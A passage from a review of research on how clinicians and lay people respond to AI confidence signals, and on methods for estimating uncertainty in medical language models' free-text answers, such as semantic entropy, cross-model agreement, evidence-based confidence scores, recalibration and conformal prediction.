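Clinical use involves factors that examinations leave out, such as a doctor's workload, working habits and willingness to read a draft closely. For example, editing ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors, a difference that a hospital would not have found by testing only the software.

But doctors' corrections are an incomplete record of errors, because doctors may miss some. To find out how many they miss, someone would have to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, and do the same for notes that doctors wrote themselves. Anderson told Federal Practitioner, in an article that The Hospitalist carries, that no current research examined the edited note that enters the patient's chart.

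The UC Davis questionnaire recorded errors and their severity, but not the model's confidence. If a vendor stored the token probabilities for each sentence of a draft, researchers could test whether they were lower for sentences that independent reviewers found to be false, and calculate an AUROC for real notes. Without this test, a hospital cannot know whether highlighting the lowest-confidence sentences would direct its doctors to the errors.

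Patient outcomes are the hardest to measure, because serious harm from a single note is probably rare. If doctors caught 90% of the serious errors in drafts, 40 of the roughly 400 estimated for the UC Davis pilot would enter the record. If 1% of those injured someone, they would cause an average of 0.4 injuries, so a pilot of that size would most likely have none. At the same rates, errors in a health system that drafted a million notes a year would injure about 53 people annually.

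## Experiments with people: how clinicians and patients respond to AI confidence

A model's wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Hospitals count on doctors to catch errors before that happens, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Experiments can test this directly because researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how often people follow those answers.

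### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

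The review also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
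| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. This experiment did not involve a language model. Fluent text might make people defer even more, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

### AI-trained physicians and planted errors

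The 2025 randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

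Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases they affected.

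The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from flawed recommendations misleading physicians and how much came from physicians missing the correct advice that the other group received. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

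Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial that compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics describes a widespread tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, a tendency strongest among highly trained experts. A useful confidence signal would therefore have to make doctors more sceptical of wrong answers without making them reject more of the right ones.

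### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

When a doctor and a model give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied the model or reached the same conclusion independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to separate these possibilities. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses during every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only 140.

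| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among the physician's top three | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 55.8% | 38.8% |

The second row covers only the 98 consultations in which the assistant was wrong. Physicians made the same error as the assistant more than half of the time when they could see its suggestion and 39% of the time when they couldn't, so copying doesn't explain all the shared errors. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so it is only a possible sign of overreliance.

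The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was about eight points lower with the assistant than without it. That analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because a doctor who changes a right answer makes it wrong. The comparison favoured the assistant because physicians without it could not look anything up. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

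### Whether explanations help doctors find errors

If a model shows its reasoning, a doctor might spot the faulty step. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested this with 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital. Each physician considered five real cases of rare blood diseases in three steps:

1. They read the admission record and gave a diagnosis without help.
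2. They saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 and answered again.
3. They saw the model's reasoning and gave a final answer.

The list improved the scores of less experienced physicians and of senior physicians from other fields, but it made no significant difference to blood specialists' scores. The reasoning did not significantly improve any group's scores further.

When the list did not include the correct diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were 46 times higher than with a list that included the diagnosis, and 54 times higher after the physicians had also read the reasoning. The reasoning therefore did not help them overcome the omission. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, and the confidence interval for the first runs from 6 to 5,868.

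The result is also less alarming than it sounds because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones, and a doctor who is stuck is unlikely to improve after reading ten wrong suggestions. It is therefore better evidence that a wrong list fails to help than that it does harm. The physicians rated the model's information as less useful when the list was wrong, but they gave those ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed the problem in time.

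A larger experiment found more benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Some worked alone, while others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

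| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the last column shows how often radiologists gave the first diagnosis listed when it was wrong. This figure is surprising because a list of five possibilities seems to suggest more doubt than a single answer. Perhaps the short justification beside each item made the first diagnosis look like the result of a careful comparison.

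However, GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could explain part of the radiologists' gain. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But on cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from only four to seven cases per format, so one or two unusually convincing errors could have had a large effect.

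### Experience and the order of information

Patients usually have less knowledge than doctors with which to check an AI's explanation. A dermatology study published in August 2026 compared almost 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. For lay people, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, explanations would help lay people on average only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time.

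Physicians' accuracy stayed steady when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did. More training also appeared to be protective in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents.

But physicians in the dermatology study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. This may help explain why results differ between experiments. In Yu and colleagues' study, physicians had to give a diagnosis first, whereas in Cusacovich and colleagues' study, the assistant displayed suggestions throughout the consultation.

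*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. This is reassuring, but the trial included no planted errors, and physicians could have followed a few wrong suggestions among many ordinary consultations without visibly changing the notes as a whole.

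### What readers infer from the wording

None of these experiments with clinicians varied a displayed confidence score. The research on how people respond to expressions of uncertainty was done mostly with lay people, and some of it was outside medicine.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a non-medical test by varying the opening words. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". With the neutral opening "I would answer it's", they relied on it 68% of the time. People therefore seem to treat a plain statement as fairly confident, and models usually write in plain statements.

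*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probability. The 301 participants were members of the public, and the questions came from general examinations and trivia. They read the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table compares the AUROC of the two measures.

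| | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, but people who read the models' explanations could tell them apart little better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

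A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at identifying wrong answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". A patient could therefore find a long, detailed reply more convincing without being better able to judge whether it is correct.

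Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one. Readers of these responses gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, none of the readers had used a system whose wording always matched, and regular users might learn to rely on such wording more.

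Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could choose a different option from the model's, but most lacked the knowledge to find the right one. Across all the experiments, participants who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

### Expressions of doubt on medical questions

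In an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 members of the public eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links, and everyone could search the internet. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half of its answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

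The first and last columns below come from the paper. I calculated the middle two from its averages, so they are approximate.

| | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 95% | 67% | 63.9% |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 96% | 60% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 98% | 52% | 72.8% |
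| No AI | 58.4% | 83% | 34% | 74.2% |

For participants without the AI, "agreed" means they happened to give the same answer as the AI. First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with an AI that expressed no doubt. General doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The researchers added doubt to answers at random, so it gave no information about which answers were wrong. The improvement must therefore have come from participants being more careful. When an answer included first-person doubt, 34% said they had searched the internet themselves, compared with 23% when it did not. Participants were about equally accurate on answers with and without doubt, which suggests that the doubt made them more careful in general.

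Even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants did no better than people without the AI, partly because the AI was wrong half of the time. They were also less willing to use the system, with an average willingness score of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the AI that expressed no doubt. This reluctance may be sensible given how often the system was wrong, but it would be a poor response to one that was nearly always right.

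Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used the same kind of medical questions to test how finely a system should mark uncertainty. Their 192 participants had no medical occupation. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

- **A single score for the whole answer.** Participants became less confident in their own answers, but did not agree with the AI significantly more or less often.
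- **A score for each step of the argument.** Participants clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and also searched the web less.
- **Red highlighting on uncertain words.** Agreement with the AI rose from 67% to 73%.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The reduction in checking is the most worrying result. Participants who saw a score for each step may have felt that the steps had already been checked. A mostly unmarked answer may also look more reliable than one with no highlighting at all.

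The confidence scores may have been poor, since the researchers made them broadly consistent across the three displays but did not select them for quality. The results might therefore not apply to a display with more accurate scores. The displays also differed in the source and appearance of their scores, as well as in level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model stated the other scores when prompted.

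### General warnings about AI

Most chatbots show a general warning instead of a score. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a short disclaimer of this kind with more detailed explanations of risk in a preregistered experiment with 500 members of the public. Some participants read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read why language models produce such errors. Participants then viewed scripted health conversations with a chatbot and answered questions about their trust in AI.

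The detailed warnings reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of people who saw only the disclaimer would trust AI more than the average person who read the detailed warnings. Health-specific warnings reduced trust further. But participants did not become more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

Participants varied around this average. With the warnings, those who knew more about AI were more confident in deciding when to use it, while those who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. Only two questions measured knowledge of AI, so the first result needs confirmation. The warnings did little to change participants' preference for chatbots over traditional search for emotional companionship.

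The experiment measured attitudes, and participants never had to accept or reject a particular answer, so it doesn't show whether lower trust would make them better at catching errors or make them reject right and wrong answers alike. Participants could also feel confident about when to rely on AI without being good at judging it.

### When showing confidence would help

Supporters of confidence displays argue that they help people choose which answers to check. Yu and colleagues suggest withholding answers below a confidence threshold or labelling them as uncertain. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, thinks a good health AI should sometimes clearly tell users not to rely heavily on its answer. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this view, since readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal probability, which was reasonably informative.

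The argument against showing confidence scores is that unreliable scores can mislead doctors about which answers to check. The examination studies found that stated confidence is often almost the same for right and wrong answers. A high score on a wrong answer could also discourage a doctor from checking it when they otherwise would have. General warnings avoid false precision, but they don't help doctors choose which answers to check.

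Both arguments can be right, depending on the score and the person. Checking an answer improves accuracy only if the person's own method is more reliable than the model on that kind of question. Suppose someone gets 74% of questions right by searching, like the participants without AI in Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment. In Bentegeac and colleagues' examination test, about 66% of GPT-4o's answers below the best token-probability threshold were right, compared with 98% of those above it. Replacing the low-probability answers with search results would raise accuracy on those questions by about eight percentage points, but replacing the high-probability answers would lower it by 24. If the score did not separate right answers from wrong ones, the person could not use it to decide which answers to replace.

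Accurate scores could be more useful in a clinic than in these experiments with lay people, because doctors have better ways to check an answer, such as examining the patient again or ordering a test. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same set of answers with accurate scores, randomly shuffled scores, or no scores. They would need to count both the errors that doctors caught and the correct answers that doctors abandoned. Meanwhile, hospitals could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, a step that does not depend on the quality of any score.

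## Estimating uncertainty in free text: repeated answers, semantic entropy and conformal prediction

On multiple-choice questions, the token probability of the answer letter often separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. A written diagnosis has no answer letter and can be worded in many ways, so researchers have tried to estimate uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly, comparing different models, checking the diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, and correcting confidence scores using cases with known answers.

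### One diagnosis, many wordings

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the reply "pulmonary embolism", 0.25 to "PE", 0.15 to "a blood clot in the lung" and 0.30 to "pneumonia". The first three replies name the same disease, so pulmonary embolism has a total probability of 0.70, compared with 0.30 for pneumonia. Comparing only the sequence probabilities of the replies "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia" would miss this difference, because both are 0.30.

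Averaging token probabilities can hide doubt about the one token that matters, such as the digit of a dose. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a type of drug poisoning. The diagnosis was five tokens long, starting with "Ant", "ich", "olin" and "ergic". The model was very uncertain about "Ant", which largely determined the diagnosis, but the tokens that completed the term were highly probable, so the average probability was 0.754.

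### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, whatever their wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into a general test for one kind of hallucination. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times at a temperature above zero. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
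2. Software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more groups.

If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose that seven of ten answers mean pulmonary embolism, two mean pneumonia and one means heart attack. Then

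$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

Semantic entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it is 0 if they all have the same meaning and about 2.30 if each has a different meaning.

This version only counts answers, so it works on commercial models that don't supply token probabilities. Another version weights each group by the sequence probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

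The grouping step can go wrong. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia", but not the reverse, so a rule that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in separate groups and makes the model look less certain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen with the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998". In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025), the same model answered each question 15 times and grouped the answers. A model that confuses two diseases may also put them in the same group.

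Entropy can also wrongly indicate strong disagreement when each answer is a list of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools every diagnosis from every sampled list, calculates the entropy and flags cases above a threshold for review. If five samples all list the same three diseases, each disease makes up a third of the pool, so the entropy is the maximum for three groups even though the samples agree perfectly.

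A doctor also cannot use an entropy of 0.80 as a percentage. *Calibrated?* divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of answer options and subtracts the result from 1 to get a confidence score. With four options, the example above gives a confidence of 0.42, whereas the share of answers for pulmonary embolism is 0.70. Both numbers come from the same ten answers, and neither is necessarily the chance that the patient has pulmonary embolism.

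### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is designed to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including a life sciences set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' internal representations reached 0.687 and did worse when its training questions differed from the test questions. The study used small and medium-sized open models from 2023, so the gap between methods matters more than the exact scores.

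Like other measures based on repeated answers, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats, because ten identical answers give an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Ren and colleagues describe how this can happen when a patient reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has learned to favour common diseases may answer "flu" nearly every time, even though the evidence is weak.

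*Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes using sequence probabilities when all the samples fall into one group. This distinguishes repeated answers with low probability from those with high probability, but it cannot detect an error that the model assigns a high probability every time.

Long texts need extra steps because two drafts can cover different facts without contradicting each other. To test biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used software to split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they compared those answers with the original claim. A similar test of a consultation note with 30 claims would need at least 90 extra answers. It would also miss omissions, because it would test only what the note contains.

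### Diagnosis, treatment and medical specialties

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended an earlier comparison that had used open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. In the earlier work, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered each question 15 times, and two measures of agreement did best overall:

- **Similarity of meaning.** Software converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how close the answers were. This had the best discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. However, most scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so they needed recalibration on reference cases before anyone could read them as percentages.
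- **A count of matching answers.** GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers agreed with the most common one. The AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.74, but the scores were better calibrated without reference cases.

Nearly all the measures worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. GPT-4's best AUROC was 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment, possibly because several treatments may be reasonable even though the answer key accepts only one. A model that varies between two acceptable drugs then looks uncertain, and one that always picks an acceptable drug missing from the key looks confidently wrong.

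Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The models were given four options but wrote out their answers, and the researchers grouped the ten sampled answers to each question by the option chosen. This is easier than grouping by meaning, so the results are probably better than they would be for truly free text. The table shows results for two models trained to reason at length, on questions from six common specialties.

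| | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Sequence probability | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

The third row shows Testoni and Calixto's method, which requires less computation because it needs one answer instead of ten. It uses the length of the model's reasoning, the number of questions it contains and the number of times "Wait" appears. A simple statistical model, fitted to questions with known answers, converts these measures into a confidence score. The method had the best calibration in the table, but for s1.1-32B it separated correct from incorrect answers no better than sequence probability did.

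No model had the best uncertainty estimates on every measure. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC on every type of question, but it had the lowest overall accuracy and poor calibration. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, at 71.5%, but its semantic entropy had the worst discrimination and calibration on those questions. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy on procedures would have had unusually poor warning of its errors.

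The AUROC also varied by specialty. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. In speech and language pathology it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model answered only 31% of the questions correctly. Every other model also answered between 27% and 35% of them correctly, so the questions or the answer key may be faulty.

The calibration figures for GPT-4.1 in that specialty are hard to believe. Testoni and Calixto report that its ECE and Brier score average 0.016, so its Brier score could be at most 0.032. A model that is right 31% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones should have a Brier score of at least about 0.21.

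Agreement has been less useful in tests without answer options. Ren and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 to name diagnoses in their own words, often from incomplete information. The best agreement measure reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.69, depending on the model and dataset. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports results for semantic entropy on questions about medical images. For three open models, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.75 on open-ended questions and 0.53 to 0.61 on closed ones, such as yes-or-no questions. An AUROC above 0.8 on examination questions is therefore weak evidence that the method would find errors in a clinic.

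### Twenty answers to each ultrasound case

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested repeated answers on commercial models. Each model answered each of 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also calculated a combined score by multiplying an option's share of the answers by its average stated confidence. If a model chooses option A in 12 of 20 answers, with an average confidence of 80%, the option's combined score is 0.6 × 80, or 48.

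| | Accuracy, majority of 20 | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, share of answers that agree | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The benefit of repetition depended on the model. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was almost useless, but agreement between its answers was informative. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the first stated confidence did slightly better than agreement. With only 94 cases, most estimates are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

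Han and colleagues favour the combined score, the only measure that discriminated significantly better than chance for all four models. However, they devised it after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new cases. It also had a built-in advantage for calibration because it can never exceed the share of answers that agree. Since these models were overconfident, lowering their scores would tend to improve calibration even if stated confidence added no information. GPT-5's ECE was 0.206 for agreement and 0.098 for the combined score.

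Repeated errors were a problem here too. Taking the majority of 20 answers raised Claude's score from 46 to 52 cases but lowered Gemini's from 70 to 68. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini's wrong answers tended to recur, so voting could not correct them.

The method was also slow. One GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average, and 20 took about 29 minutes. About ten repetitions gave stable results, but with GPT-5 these still took 16 minutes. Requesting the answers simultaneously would reduce the wait but not the cost.

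### Agreement between different models

Models from different companies might make different mistakes, in which case agreement between them would be stronger evidence of a correct answer than agreement between one model's repeated answers. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested this with 34 models and 169 radiology questions. The models answered each question first unaided and then with a shared evidence report that an automated system had compiled from a radiology reference.

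| | Unaided | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of models choosing the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Median share when that answer was right | 88% | 97% |
| Median share when that answer was wrong | 56% | 59% |
| Average share of models with the right answer | 74% | 81% |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |

Agreement was a useful signal in both conditions, because the models agreed much more when the most common answer was right. The report helped the average model and agreement increased, but the majority was right on four fewer questions.

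An increase in agreement between the models was almost no evidence that the majority answer was correct. The majority was right on 95 of the 106 questions where agreement rose (90%), compared with 88% of all 169 questions. The other 11 questions where agreement rose are more troubling because the models moved closer to agreeing on a wrong answer.

Strong agreement on a wrong answer was rare. Farajiamiri and colleagues looked for questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed but fewer than 40% were right. They found one when the models answered without the report and three when they answered with it. A doctor who consulted several models would have little reason to doubt such an answer. Giving all the models the same evidence also makes their errors less independent.

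### Confidence that depends on the evidence gathered

Agreement between answers does not show whether the model has enough information. A patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever might have appendicitis, gastroenteritis or a urinary tract infection. Even if "appendicitis" turns out to be right, those symptoms alone do not justify high confidence in it. Ren and colleagues designed MedConf to take this into account:

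1. The model proposes a diagnosis.
2. A search tool finds 15 relevant passages in medical texts, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a rating for importance.
3. The model marks each symptom as supported by what the patient has said, contradicted by it, or missing.
4. The model uses these marks and the ratings to give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

In the example, the fever supports appendicitis, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is 30. A doctor can also see from the list what to ask next, which a percentage alone cannot show.

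Ren and colleagues compared MedConf with 27 other methods on three sets of cases, giving the models between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.672 to 0.796, which were 0.02 to 0.11 above the best rival method. Even at these scores, many wrong diagnoses still ranked above right ones.

In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's ordinary stated confidence rose almost in step with its accuracy as the researchers revealed more of each case, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on every dataset. But that confidence was still a poor guide to individual patients, with an AUROC of only 0.68 on one of the conversation datasets and 0.63 on the other.

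MedConf was also less sensitive to repetition. When the researchers added reworded copies of one or two exchanges from the conversation, ordinary stated confidence varied by 48% on average for the same patient, while MedConf's score varied by 12%.

In simulated consultations, the software kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold and then gave a diagnosis.

| Confidence measure | Average number of utterances | Accuracy |
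|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between answers | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability was high from the start, so the software stopped too early. MedConf was as accurate as stated confidence with about 29% fewer utterances. These results depend partly on the threshold, and a higher one might have improved the results for token probability. An accuracy of 36% is far too low for unsupervised use.

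MedConf's scores are probably misleading in some cases, because it checks how well the symptoms fit the proposed diagnosis but does not separately score the alternatives. If a patient has a dangerous disease that closely resembles a common one, MedConf could give the common one a high score. It could also give a correct diagnosis a lower score when the patient's symptoms are unusual for that disease.

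### Recalibration on reference cases

Recalibration takes the scores a model already gives and adjusts them to match its accuracy on cases with known answers. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces the original confidence $c$ with

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+d)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $d$ to fit the reference cases. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 60% of the time, the new score for them should be close to 60%.

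Byun and colleagues tested this on open models that answer questions about medical images. All eight models were overconfident, with average confidence between 64% and 95% but accuracy between 43% and 65%. For three medium-sized models, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of stated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042, while the best prompt change reduced it only to 0.356.

However, the AUROC did not change, because Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order as long as $a$ is positive. If scaling lowers the confidence of a wrong answer from 95% to 60% and that of a right answer from 90% to 52%, the wrong answer still ranks higher.

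Recalibration is still valuable, since a doctor who sees 60% instead of 95% knows that the answer needs checking.

Changing the order requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score that estimates how much an answer depends on the image. The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and software compares the two sets of answers. Including this score raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all questions and 7.3 points on open ones. The benefit on closed questions was inconsistent.

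As few as 10 to 25 reference cases gave most of the benefit, and using more than 100 to 200 added little. A hospital could label that many cases, but they would have to resemble its own work, because a model such as GPT-6 Luna can need opposite corrections for examination questions and diagnostic vignettes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a confidence score. The user chooses an error target, such as 10%, and the method uses reference cases to decide how large the sets must be. Suppose a hospital has 199 cases with confirmed diagnoses:

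1. The model answers each case 20 times. The case's score is 1 minus the share of answers that name the correct diagnosis. If 17 of the 20 are correct, the score is 0.15.
2. The hospital puts the 199 scores in order, from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (199 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 180th.
3. For a new patient, the model again answers 20 times. The set contains every diagnosis whose own score, 1 minus its share of the answers, is at or below the cut-off.

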